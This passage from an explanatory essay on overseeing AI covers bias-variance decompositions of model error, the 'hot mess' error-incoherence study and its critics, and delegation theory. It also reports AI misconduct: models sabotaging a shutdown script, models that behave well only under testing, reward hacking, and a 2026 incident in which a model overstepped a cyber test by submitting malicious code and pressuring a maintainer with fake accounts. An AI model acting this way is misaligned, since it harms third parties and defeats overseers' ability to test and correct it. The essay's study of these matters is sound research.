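If F(x) is x², this is the squared error. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that the expected loss is always the sum of noise, bias and variance. The one change is to the centre of the predictions, which is now the value of y at which F′(y) equals its average over training samples. The class includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers and language models. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, extends the result to losses that become Bregman divergences after a change of scale, and one of these suits the bed forecast well. If d is the number of days by which a forecast falls short, let

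cost = eᵈ − d − 1

A forecast that is 3 days too short has a loss of about 16, while one that is 3 days too long has a loss of about 2. If all of A's and B's errors are too short, A's average loss is 0.72 and B's is about 220. With this loss function, premise 1 holds for at least these two systems, because the more dangerous one has the higher average loss.

But it weakens premise 6, which matches each component to a remedy. If B's errors occur at random from run to run, variance accounts for 99% of its squared error. Under the new loss, bias accounts for about 98% of the total, because the rare bad forecasts pull the centre of the predictions to 5.4 days short. The remedy for bias is supposed to be a better model. Yet the plain average of many independent runs is only a tenth of a day short and has a loss of about 0.005. An overseer who followed the earlier table of remedies would replace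 the model when averaging its runs would have been enough.

Heskes also proves that, among continuous losses that are zero only for an exact prediction, no others split this cleanly. Absolute error doesn't, and neither does right-or-wrong loss, which is why the sign of Domingos's variance term depends on the right answer. A loss that is zero until an error reaches 5 days and a squared error with a cap are also outside the family, although either might describe the real harm better. All these losses are added up case by case, so 1,000 faults in one day count the same as 1,000 faults spread over three years.

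Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each harm and know which harms to measure. None of OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, so no weighting of their results could have accounted for it.

### Too few cases to estimate either term

Rare errors are the hardest part of the problem to fix. In a test of 100 patients, B has a 37% chance of making no errors and so looking better than A. Weighting harm more heavily doesn't help. Under the exponential loss, B's average loss on the same test is zero if no bad case turns up and at least 220 if one does. Heskes notes that Bregman divergences are inherently sensitive to outliers. An overseer who cares about disasters wants that sensitivity, but it also makes the estimate depend on a handful of cases.

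Ron and colleagues admitted each program only after it passed 200 random test cases. A program that fails 387 times in a million has a 93% chance of passing such a test. As a rule of thumb, n cases without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. That limits only the total failure rate. To separate bias from variance, the developer would have to refit the model many times and test each version on enough cases to see several failures. An overseer will seldom have enough data to do this for the failures that matter most. Cecchetti and colleagues add that AI trained on past data performs poorly in events nobody foresaw, and no number of ordinary test cases will include those.

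An overseer can still look for such failures with stress tests like those on the kidney model. These tests can find a fault, but they don't show how often it will occur in use, because the tester picks the cases. The overseer can also limit the damage. A hospital could release an update to a few wards first, keep the old version ready, and have a person review any forecast that differs from the simple rule's by more than a few days. These limits don't require an estimate of how rare the failure is, which matters even more if a system might choose when to fail.

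## Measuring bias and variance in language models

Premise 3, which holds that the overseer can measure both bias and variance, faces other obstacles besides rare failures. Repeatedly refitting a large language model, as Geman and colleagues did with small networks, is usually too expensive, but an outsider can ask the finished model the same question many times. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each with some randomness, so its answers can differ from run to run.

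Hägele and colleagues measured bias and variance by keeping each model fixed and averaging over runs, so their variance does not show how different the model would have been after another round of training.

Their reason for measuring was a question about very capable AI. Such a system might fail by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, which they would count as bias. Or it might act erratically, like the "hot mess" of the paper's title, which they would count as variance. They define error-incoherence as the share of error that is variance:

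error-incoherence = total variance over a set of questions / total error over the same questions

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistakes on every run, and 1 when its average answer is right and all of its error comes from variance. Because it is a share, a model can improve on both bias and variance and still have higher error-incoherence.

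Their main results use a version for probabilities. On each run, the model gives every answer option a probability. Call this list f, and let y be the list with 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one list, q, is from another, p, and is zero only when they match:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) · log( p(c) / q(c) ), summed over the options c

The error on one run is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. With E for the average over runs,

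E[−log f(right answer)] = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

The first term on the right is the bias, which is already on the scale of a squared bias, and the second is the variance. There is no noise term because Hägele and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer. The centre f̄ is calculated by averaging the logarithm of each option's probability, undoing the logarithm, and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. As in Pfau's general result, the centre is not the ordinary average.

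Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on one run and 0.5 on another. The centre of the two predictions gives the right option 0.75. The average error is 0.40, of which 0.29 is bias and 0.11 is variance, so error-incoherence is 28%.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind today's best. They took two multiple-choice tests, GPQA on graduate-level science and MMLU on general knowledge. They answered each question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes some sensitivity to the prompt. On SWE-bench, the models tried to fix reported faults in real software, with 30 runs for each of 500 tasks. A fourth set of questions covered topics such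 as self-preservation and accepting changes to the model's training objectives, with the safe answer scored as correct. Thirty runs gave stable averages for a whole set of questions, though not necessarily for any single question.

On SWE-bench, automatic checks called unit tests either pass or fail the model's code. If the code passes a given test with probability p, the expected squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is p. For a whole task, if we pick one of the test failures at random and run the model again, error-incoherence is the chance that the new code passes that test.

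Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much reasoning the models did, or how many actions they took, and found that variance made up a larger share of the error as length increased. They call this their most robust finding. Questions that take more reasoning or actions also tend to be harder, so the researchers split the runs on each GPQA question and SWE-bench task at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half.

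This does not prove that long reasoning causes scatter. For some questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one answer and a long argument to several, which would produce the same pattern in any model. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that developers provide, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An overseer could reasonably check the answer after an unusually long run, but cutting the reasoning short might not make the model's answers more consistent.

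A random slip early in a run may become a premise for everything that follows. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a study of fabricated claims in language models' answers, describes sampling as converting spread into bias, because every later step inherits the token the model happened to pick. Whether the error looks like bias or variance may then depend on where the overseer restarts the run. If the model starts again from the question, the slip may not recur, so it looks like variance. If the model continues from a transcript that contains the slip, the mistake is likely to return, so it looks like bias.

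The effect of model size was mixed. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose because variance fell more slowly than bias, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

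Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They take this to suggest that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. They also cite a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence.

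In the o4-mini experiment described earlier, averaging answers cut the variance but not the bias. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, give a condition for whether a vote among many runs will settle on the right answer. Let p be the chance that one run is right, and κ the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong one. The right answer wins if

p − κ(1 − p) > 0

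If a model is right 40% of the time, its correct answer wins a vote across many runs when half of its wrong answers coincide (0.40 against 0.30) but loses when 80% of them do (0.40 against 0.48). Adding runs changes neither the model's accuracy, p, nor the share of its wrong answers that coincide, κ. Shen and Yao found that wrong answers clustered more in larger models on questions where a vote of 20 runs failed. A larger model may therefore repeat the same mistake more often on questions it usually gets wrong, even if variance makes up a growing share of its overall error.

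Shen and Yao found that asking Qwen3-8B to review its own work helped little. They looked at cases where it had reached the right answer partway through its reasoning but finished with a wrong one. When asked to choose between the two, it picked the right answer in 7% of cases on one test and in none on another. Asking three other models to solve the question independently worked better. They did this whenever the midway and final answers differed, which happened on about 17% of questions, and it raised accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons.

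### Errors in the training objective

A model can also be biased because it has learned the wrong task well. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

Bias can be split into BIAS_MESA, the average gap between the model's output and its training target, and BIAS_SPEC, the average gap between that target and what the user wants to predict. Suppose a ward wants to know when patients will be fit to leave, but trains its model on when they actually left, which is a day later on average because of delays in arranging transport and home care. If the model's forecasts average half a day more than the recorded stays, BIAS_MESA is 0.5 days, BIAS_SPEC is 1 day and the total is 1.5 days. Testing the forecasts against hospital records would reveal only the half day, because the records include the same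 delays as the training data.

The two parts can also offset each other. If the recorded stays average a day too long for the ward's real purpose, and the forecasts average half a day less than the recorded stays, the forecasts are half a day too long. Training the model to match the records perfectly would double its bias to a full day, even though its test score would improve.

Hägele and colleagues believe that their own tasks had no meaningful error in the objective, but they worry that BIAS_SPEC could come to dominate elsewhere, because greater capability should shrink variance and BIAS_MESA but does not correct a badly chosen objective. They therefore want relatively more research on goal misspecification and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training objective in a way its developers did not intend.

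Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that their framework compares answers with fixed benchmark labels, and so cannot detect when a model stays consistent but its outputs gradually drift away from reality. She is right about fixed tests, but this drift is a form of bias, and an overseer could measure it with fresh outcomes, as in the earlier example of the new discharge policy. Getting those outcomes in time is difficult. Kinne has an interest in the question because she founded VeracIQ, a method for detecting such drift.

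### What counts as incoherent

The version of the abstract on the ICLR conference site calls the measure "incoherence". In an online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that this is easily confused with the word's ordinary meaning. In everyday use, an incoherent agent can't carry out a plan, but under the paper's definition, an AI system that easily outmanoeuvred people could count as more incoherent than they are if its few errors were inconsistent. One of the paper's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

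RobertM also thought that the abstract gave too much weight to the cases where larger models were more incoherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author who had proposed the hot mess theory in 2023, replied that incoherence rose robustly with intelligence in two of the three settings, and that the third was mixed. Overall, he concluded more modestly that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. That seems fair, but the two settings with a robust increase were the survey and the small imitation networks, while the mixed one was the only test of actual language models.

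RobertM questioned whether a high ratio should reassure anyone. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but he saw no reason to conclude that it wouldn't coherently act against people's interests. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would still be a much better position, because if the model did pursue a goal it was not trained for, it would be less likely to pursue the same one in every copy and at every moment. He made an exception for models trained directly towards a bad goal.

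His answer depends on bias being a sign of goals, which it probably isn't in most of these experiments. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may just have the chemistry wrong. RobertM makes this point about the small imitation networks, whose bias came from a lack of ability rather than a leaning towards another objective. Sohl-Dickstein did not see a clear difference between lacking ability and having another objective, and said he would trust measured trends in small systems over thought experiments about superintelligent ones. The questions about self-preservation come closer to measuring goals, but they test what a model writes about itself, which may differ from what it does.

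RobertM also complained that the paper assumes away models that deceive their overseers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. But a test would reveal that bias only if it included the situations in which the model acts on its aims. A model that behaves well whenever someone is testing it would show neither bias nor variance.

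### How a more accurate model can score as less coherent

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem in the arithmetic. They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the code that Hägele and colleagues released. The ratios below come from Graham and colleagues, and the other columns follow from the same definitions.

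| Nine answers to one question | Error | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 8 times, wrong once | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 1.000 |
| Right once, the same wrong answer 8 times | 24.6 | 21.5 | 3.1 | 0.125 |
| Right 4 times, wrong answers 3 times and twice | 15.4 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 0.997 |
| Each answer 3 times | 18.4 | 1.1 | 17.3 | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times in nine gets the highest possible incoherence score, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine gets 0.125, although both have the same variance.

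This happens because the method finds the centre of the answers by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. When a model answers with a single letter, the code gives that letter a probability of almost 1. It gives each other letter about 10⁻¹², whose logarithm is about −27.6, instead of zero, whose logarithm is infinite. Over nine runs, an answer that the model picks eight times therefore has an average logarithm of about −3.1, and one that it picks once has about −24.6. After undoing the logarithms, the common answer is about two billion times as probable as the rare one. The centre therefore gives practically all the probability to the most common answer, even when the answers varied between runs.

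Let L be 27.6, p_g the share of runs that give the right answer, and p_m the share that give the most common answer. Graham and colleagues derive these approximations:

error ≈ (1 − p_g) · L

bias ≈ (p_m − p_g) · L

variance ≈ (1 − p_m) · L

When the most common answer is right, p_m equals p_g, so the bias is zero and all of the error is variance. This holds whether the model is wrong on half of its runs or on one in a thousand.

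Squared error reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The first two models in the table would then score 0.89 and 0.11. As the SWE-bench arithmetic showed, when an item has only two possible outcomes, the ratio on that item equals the model's success rate.

A score of 1.000 fairly describes the first model's errors, since its one mistake differed from its usual answer and another run would probably have fixed it. But the model nearly always gave the same, correct answer, so an overseer who read the score as a warning of erratic behaviour would be watching the wrong system.

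The same arithmetic can create a trend in error-incoherence with model size. Over many questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. In this invented example, two models each answer ten questions ten times.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 5 | 1 |
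| Other questions | 5, each right on 7 runs of 10 | 9, each right on 9 runs of 10 |
| Departures from the usual answer, out of 100 | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong answers, out of 100 | 65 | 19 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The large model is more accurate and steadier than the small one, but its error-incoherence is twice as high. The small model's error-incoherence is low mainly because it makes so many consistent mistakes.

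Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures: the entropy of the answers (a standard measure of spread), how often two runs disagreed, how often a run departed from the usual answer, and how often the model missed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, and they also fell on GPQA.

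The two papers are compatible. Larger models had lower variance in absolute terms, but where their bias shrank even faster, variance became a larger share of the remaining error. This criticism applies less to the finding about reasoning length. Models were less accurate on the questions that took longer, which by this arithmetic should have lowered the ratio, but it rose.

### Varied answers from a consistent model

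Even absolute variance can mislead, because a perfectly consistent model's answers may vary for good reasons. One reason Graham and colleagues discuss is that a question may be ambiguous, so different runs interpret it differently. They cite a study in which models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. Most of this apparent self-preservation disappeared once the prompt made clear that accepting shutdown took priority over the task.

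A model's answers may also vary because it has no preference. Researchers asked models to choose which of two nations' citizens to save, and inferred preferences from how often they picked each. When other researchers added a neutral option, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so some of the variation in the earlier answers may have come from forcing the model to choose.

To rule out these explanations as far as possible, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had a clearly desirable answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the score is the entropy

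H = −Σ p_k · log p_k

This measure is zero when all 20 answers are compatible. One incompatible answer in 20 gives about 0.20. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 0.06, about what a model would get if it gave one incompatible answer in 20 on 30% of the questions and none on the rest.

Models with narrow extra training were much less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, averaged 0.89, equivalent to taking about 2.4 incompatible positions equally often. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, but Graham and colleagues doubt how much researchers can learn from them about a system that consistently pursues a bad aim. Mixing ordinary examples into the narrow training data restored consistency in two other models, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few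 trials.

They also varied the framing of 20 factual questions, for example by adding a threat or a promise of a tip. When a model's answers varied appreciably, most of the variation was among answers to the same framing. For these models at least, repeating each question without changing its framing would have exposed most of the inconsistency.

The sorting was fairly reliable, as a smaller model doing the same job agreed 92% of the time on whether a set of answers contained more than one position. But a low score does not prove that a model is coherent. The researchers decided which questions were clear, and their choices may favour the answers that commercial models learn in training. Twenty runs can also miss rare behaviour.

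### Reporting the parts separately

These problems give overseers a reason to ask for the absolute values of bias and variance as well as their ratio. In the table of nine answers, the first model has an error of 3.1, all of it variance, and the second has an error of 24.6, of which 3.1 is variance. These figures show that the first model is better, but the ratios alone would make it look worse.

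Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure of consistency that avoids this problem. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, its consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The model that was right eight times in nine and the one that was right once in nine both score 0.60, but they differ in accuracy. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of releases had brought only small gains in overall reliability. They exclude breaches of safety rules from the overall score because an average could hide rare catastrophes.

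Success rates also need to be broken down. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that a system solves on every run, on some runs or never. A success rate of 70% could mean that the system always solves 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves every task 70% of the time. In the first case, the overseer can limit the system to the tasks it always solves. In the second, the overseer needs to check each result or, if nothing irreversible happens between runs, take a vote across several runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise keeps its measures separate, and sets a minimum for them before the runs begin so that nobody can choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

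Bias and variance are harder to measure when no right answer exists. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from their safety questions, they could no longer calculate bias. They converted each written answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the lists scattered. The scatter generally grew with longer reasoning, but it does not show whether the answers centered on a safe position or a dangerous one.

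An overseer can still check whether a model's choices are consistent. For example, a model that prefers option A to option B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On their strict measure, the standard model scored 41.3% without reasoning, while the much smaller Nano version scored 58.2% with it. Larger models were not always more consistent, since the mid-sized Mini did better than the standard model even when both reasoned. However, a model with thoroughly bad preferences could get a perfect score on such a test.

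Premise 3 therefore holds for variance over runs, which anyone with access to a model can estimate, and for bias on questions with trusted answers. In open-ended work, such as advising a patient's family, an overseer can measure how much the advice varies. But people must agree on what good advice would be before the overseer can measure how far the model's advice typically is from it, or calculate the total error and error-incoherence.

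## Delegating to a model whose aims may differ from the overseer's

A model may also give bad advice because it, or the company that built it, has different aims from the overseer. Premise 4 rules this out by assuming that a system's errors are mistakes and that test results also hold in use. Measuring bias doesn't show whether the errors are mistakes. For example, two forecasts of how long patients will need a bed could have the same bias of one day too long, one because its training data came from a hospital that discharges patients more slowly, and the other because its supplier earns money for every day a bed is full.

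The difference appears when someone tries to improve the forecasts. A new input, such as whether the patient has someone at home, should make the first forecast more accurate, but the second supplier could use it to work out for which patients extra days would look plausible.

Fudenberg and Liang (2026) point out in *Friend or Foe* that in ordinary machine learning, richer inputs improve decisions unless they cause a statistical problem such as overfitting. But if an AI system is misaligned, meaning that its effective objective differs from its designer's, the inputs that help it find patients a treatment would help also help it find patients the treatment would harm. The system need not be malicious or conscious. It might have learned a badly chosen training objective, which is one of the two components of bias that Hägele and colleagues identify, or it might be concealing its goals.

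### Delegation theory

Economists have a standard model for handing a decision to someone who knows more but wants something different. In this model, a principal lets an agent decide. The principal can't use payments to change what the agent wants, but can limit the agent's options. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) traces this approach to 1984 work by the economist Bengt Holmström.

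Suppose a hospital must decide how many days to reserve a bed for each patient. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and only a contractor knows it. The contractor always prefers to reserve one day too many. If the hospital fixes the number itself, its best choice is 5 days, with a mean squared error of about 8.3. If it lets the contractor choose freely, the error is 1. The best cap on the contractor's choice is 9 days, which lowers the error to about 0.87 because it stops the contractor from overshooting on the longest stays.

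Here the contractor's preference acts like statistical bias, and the hospital loses the contractor's information if it decides for itself. Letting the contractor choose freely is better than fixing the number of days as long as the contractor's bias is below about 2.9 days. However, the hospital has to know how large the bias is and be able to check that the contractor obeyed the cap. A model with thousands of parameters is harder to check than a number of days.

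### Regulating a model through a summary

Blattner and colleagues study a regulator that can't read a lender's model in full and sees only a short summary, a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen variables. The regulator can require the coefficients in the summary to take certain values, but the lender is free to choose everything the summary leaves out. Alternatively, the regulator can insist on a model simple enough for it to understand, and therefore control, completely.

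Let L(x) be the score that the lender would like to give an applicant with record x, and R(x) the score that the regulator would like. Let s be the variables in the simple model and z those in the summary. If both sides measure loss by squared error, the simple model is better for the regulator when

min over b of E[(R(x) − b·s)²] < min over c of E[(L(x) − R(x) − c·z)²]

The left side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model can't reproduce, and the right side is the part of the disagreement that the summary can't capture. Simplicity is therefore the better policy only if the disagreement is harder to describe in simple terms than the ideal score.

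One of their examples concerns credit lines secured on a home, which are a good sign in a strong economy and a bad sign in a recession. Suppose 30% of applicants have one, whether or not they have defaulted before, and the regulator and the lender disagree only about how to score it. The regulator, who worries about recessions, wants a credit line to lower the score by 10 points, while the lender wants it to raise the score by 5. A simple model based only on past defaults ignores the credit line, which gives the regulator a mean squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 × 10² = 21. A complex model with a summary that covers only past defaults lets the lender add its 5 points, which raises the error to 0.3 × 0.7 × 15², or about 47, so the regulator should insist on the simple model.

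If the lender wanted to lower the score by 4 points instead, the regulator's loss under the complex model would be only about 7.6, and the complex model would be the better choice. If the summary also covered the credit line, the regulator could set the credit line's effect directly, and the loss would fall to zero in both cases. Blattner and colleagues call such a summary targeted because its variables describe the disagreement. An agnostic summary describes the model's overall behaviour as fully as possible, but may miss the one thing the two sides disagree about.

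Flexibility can even remove a conflict. Suppose a software vendor wants accurate predictions for its usual customers' patients, and a hospital wants them for its own. A fully flexible model can give the best prediction for each kind of patient, so the vendor and hospital have nothing to disagree about. A simple model has to compromise between kinds of patient, and each side would prefer a different compromise. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not account for the bias-variance trade-off. A flexible model trained on only 1,000 cases would have to compromise too.

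### The credit-bureau test

Blattner and colleagues tested these ideas on about 300,000 credit records of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They used more than 200,000 of the records for training and held back the rest. The complex model was a set of boosted trees with 518 variables, and the simple model was a linear regression with five. Each summary also had five variables.

In the first test, the lender cared only about predicting repayment, while the regulator also wanted similar average scores for minority and other applicants. The table shows the results on the held-back records when the lender approves everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. Both gaps are in percentage points.

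| Model | Approval gap | Average score gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Complex, agnostic summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple, as the lender would fit it | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple, as the regulator would fit it | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |

The paper's introduction understates how much the simple model narrowed the approval gap. It reports a reduction of only 1.0 point, but the detailed results show the gap falling *to* 1.0 point, or to 1.8 if the lender fits the model. The regulator's simple model also had a slightly smaller gap in average scores than the complex model with a targeted summary. But the complex model nearly closed the approval gap while predicting repayment better.

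Most of that accuracy came from having more variables rather than a more flexible form. A linear regression with all 518 variables had an error of 0.096, close to the boosted trees' 0.093. Nobody can take in a formula with 518 terms, so this result doesn't support using a readable rule, but it does suggest that limiting the number of inputs reduces accuracy more here than requiring a linear form.

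In the second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession. The unrestricted lender's error in a recession was 0.178, and either summary cut it to about 0.156. The regulator's own simple model had an error of 0.175. The choice of summary mattered little because the variables that predict default in general also tend to identify the people who would default in a recession.

These results depend on the regulator knowing what the conflict is. A regulator who wrote a summary to detect unfairness might overlook a lender taking too much risk. The lender in the model also does not try to get round the restriction, because with squared error its best choice for everything outside the summary is the same with or without the restriction. A real lender might compensate elsewhere, much as the Chinese banks followed both of their central bank's instructions and still sent credit to the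 wrong borrowers.

### Planning for the best and the worst case

Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer doesn't know whether the AI shares the designer's aims. The AI decides who receives a treatment that helps some people and harms others. Each person helped counts as +1, each person harmed as −1 and each person left untreated as 0. The designer knows what share of each group the treatment would help, but not which people.

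As safeguards, the designer can fix the share of each group that the AI treats, which is easy to audit, and limit how much the AI's inputs can reveal about a person's chance of benefit. In the best case, the AI shares the designer's aim and the inputs are as useful for that aim as the limits permit. In the worst case, the AI has the opposite aim and the inputs are as useful for harm as the limits permit. The designer takes a weighted average of the two results.

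In Fudenberg and Liang's example, scaled up to whole numbers of people, treatment would help 400 of 900 patients and harm the other 500. The designer is fairly cautious and puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case.

| Policy | Best case | Worst case | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI treats 400, no limit on inputs | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| AI treats 150, no limit on inputs | +150 | −150 | −37.5 |
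| AI treats 150, limited inputs | +150 | −50 | +25 |

Without limits on inputs, a hostile AI can fill its whole quota with people the treatment would harm. Lowering the quota, like any cap on how often a system may act, reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally, so this designer does best to treat nobody.

Limiting the AI's inputs improves the possible gain relative to the possible loss. In the last row, the inputs may identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not patients whose chance is below one in three. In the best case, the AI treats 150 patients who are certain to benefit, and the other 750 each have a one-in-three chance. In the worst case, it treats 150 patients with a one-in-three chance, helping 50 and harming 100. The possible net gain is now three times the possible net loss. For a group that treatment usually helps, the limits are reversed. The inputs may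 identify patients who would be harmed, but not those especially likely to benefit, because a hostile AI would leave the latter untreated.

The designer also has to decide which groups to hand over to the AI. Treating a whole group does more good than harm if the treatment helps more than half of its members, so the treatment threshold is 50%. Fudenberg and Liang prove that a cautious designer relies on the AI only in groups whose success rate is close to this threshold. The table uses their three age groups, with cut-offs calculated from their model.

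| Age group | Treatment helps | Rely on the AI if the weight on the worst case is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.56 |

Among patients over 75, treating nobody is already right for nine in ten, so even a perfect AI could add little, while one whose aims differ from the overseer's could do a lot of damage. Limiting the AI's inputs cannot guarantee that the patients it treats have more than a 10% chance of benefit, because that is the average for the group. A fixed policy is wrong for 44% of the youngest patients, and the designer can guarantee those treated a chance of benefit much closer to one half.

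This goes against the common habit of automating easy cases and leaving borderline ones to people, because the model compares the AI with a single fixed action for the whole group. The case for handing borderline patients to the AI would be weaker if a skilled doctor could examine them and judge them well. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If harming someone were three times as bad as helping someone was good, treatment would need a success rate of 75%, and different groups would be borderline.

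The AI in this model is either fully aligned with the designer or fully opposed, and the designer decides once, without learning from results. The AI also has an exact account of how its inputs relate to outcomes, so it never makes an ordinary prediction error. Blattner and colleagues likewise leave out errors caused by limited data. Because delegation theory leaves out the variance that the bias-variance decomposition measures, it can't replace the decomposition. An overseer has to consider both this variance and the risk that the model's aims differ from their own, and neither theory provides a way to add the two.

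### Approving one use or every use

An AI system may be trustworthy enough for some decisions but not for others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) considers three properties of an agent: how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the options and situations open to it.

Herrmann and colleagues first ask when a principal should be willing to let an agent make any decision whatsoever. If the two share the same values, a 2021 theorem by Dorst and colleagues shows that the principal must totally trust the agent's beliefs. This means that, for any quantity, if the principal learns that the agent expects it to be at least t, the principal must also expect it to be at least t. If their values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that a stricter condition is needed. Once the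 principal knows what the agent believes and wants, the agent must share every strict preference the principal then has between two actions. This condition would rarely hold between a person and their doctor, and is even less likely to hold between a person and an AI system.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and you think the chance of rain is 50%. A forecaster with the same values as you will announce either 60% or 40%. You believe this forecaster is far too timid, because you think it always rains after a forecast of 60% and never after one of 40%. If the ticket costs 55 cents, you would refuse it on your own and gain nothing. You expect the forecaster to buy it only when it rains, which would gain you 22.5 cents on average. You would not do better at any price by deciding for yourself without seeing the forecast. But you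 would disagree with the forecaster about some tickets, since after a forecast of 60% you would pay 90 cents and the forecaster would not.

The options a delegate can reach can matter more than its accuracy or values. In another of their examples, Alice can reach any of three boxes with random prizes, and opens a box only if its average prize isn't negative. She gains 0.67 on average. Bob reasons as she does but can also reach two better boxes, so he gains 1.9 on average. Alice should let Bob choose even if he is misaligned in the sense that he keeps up to 1.23 for himself. If Bob's extra boxes contained large losses and he didn't share her aims, his access to them would be a reason not to let him choose.

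Approval for one use is therefore weak evidence for another. A hospital might approve a bed-forecasting model for suggesting discharge dates, then let it book transport and send messages to families. The model's accuracy and aims may not have changed, but it can now do worse harm. The principal could also learn by delegating repeatedly and watching the results, but Herrmann and colleagues warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

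### When models recognise tests

An incident in July 2026 gives reason to doubt the other half of premise 4, that what testing finds also holds in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world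 harm resulted.

High variance across runs doesn't show that a model has no aim within a run. If we treat the 43 runs as repeats of one task and count each breach as an error of 1, the expected squared error is 0.21, of which 0.17 is variance across runs. Error-incoherence is 79%, which would suggest a mostly erratic model, yet in its worst run the model carried out a plan with several steps.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour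 in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

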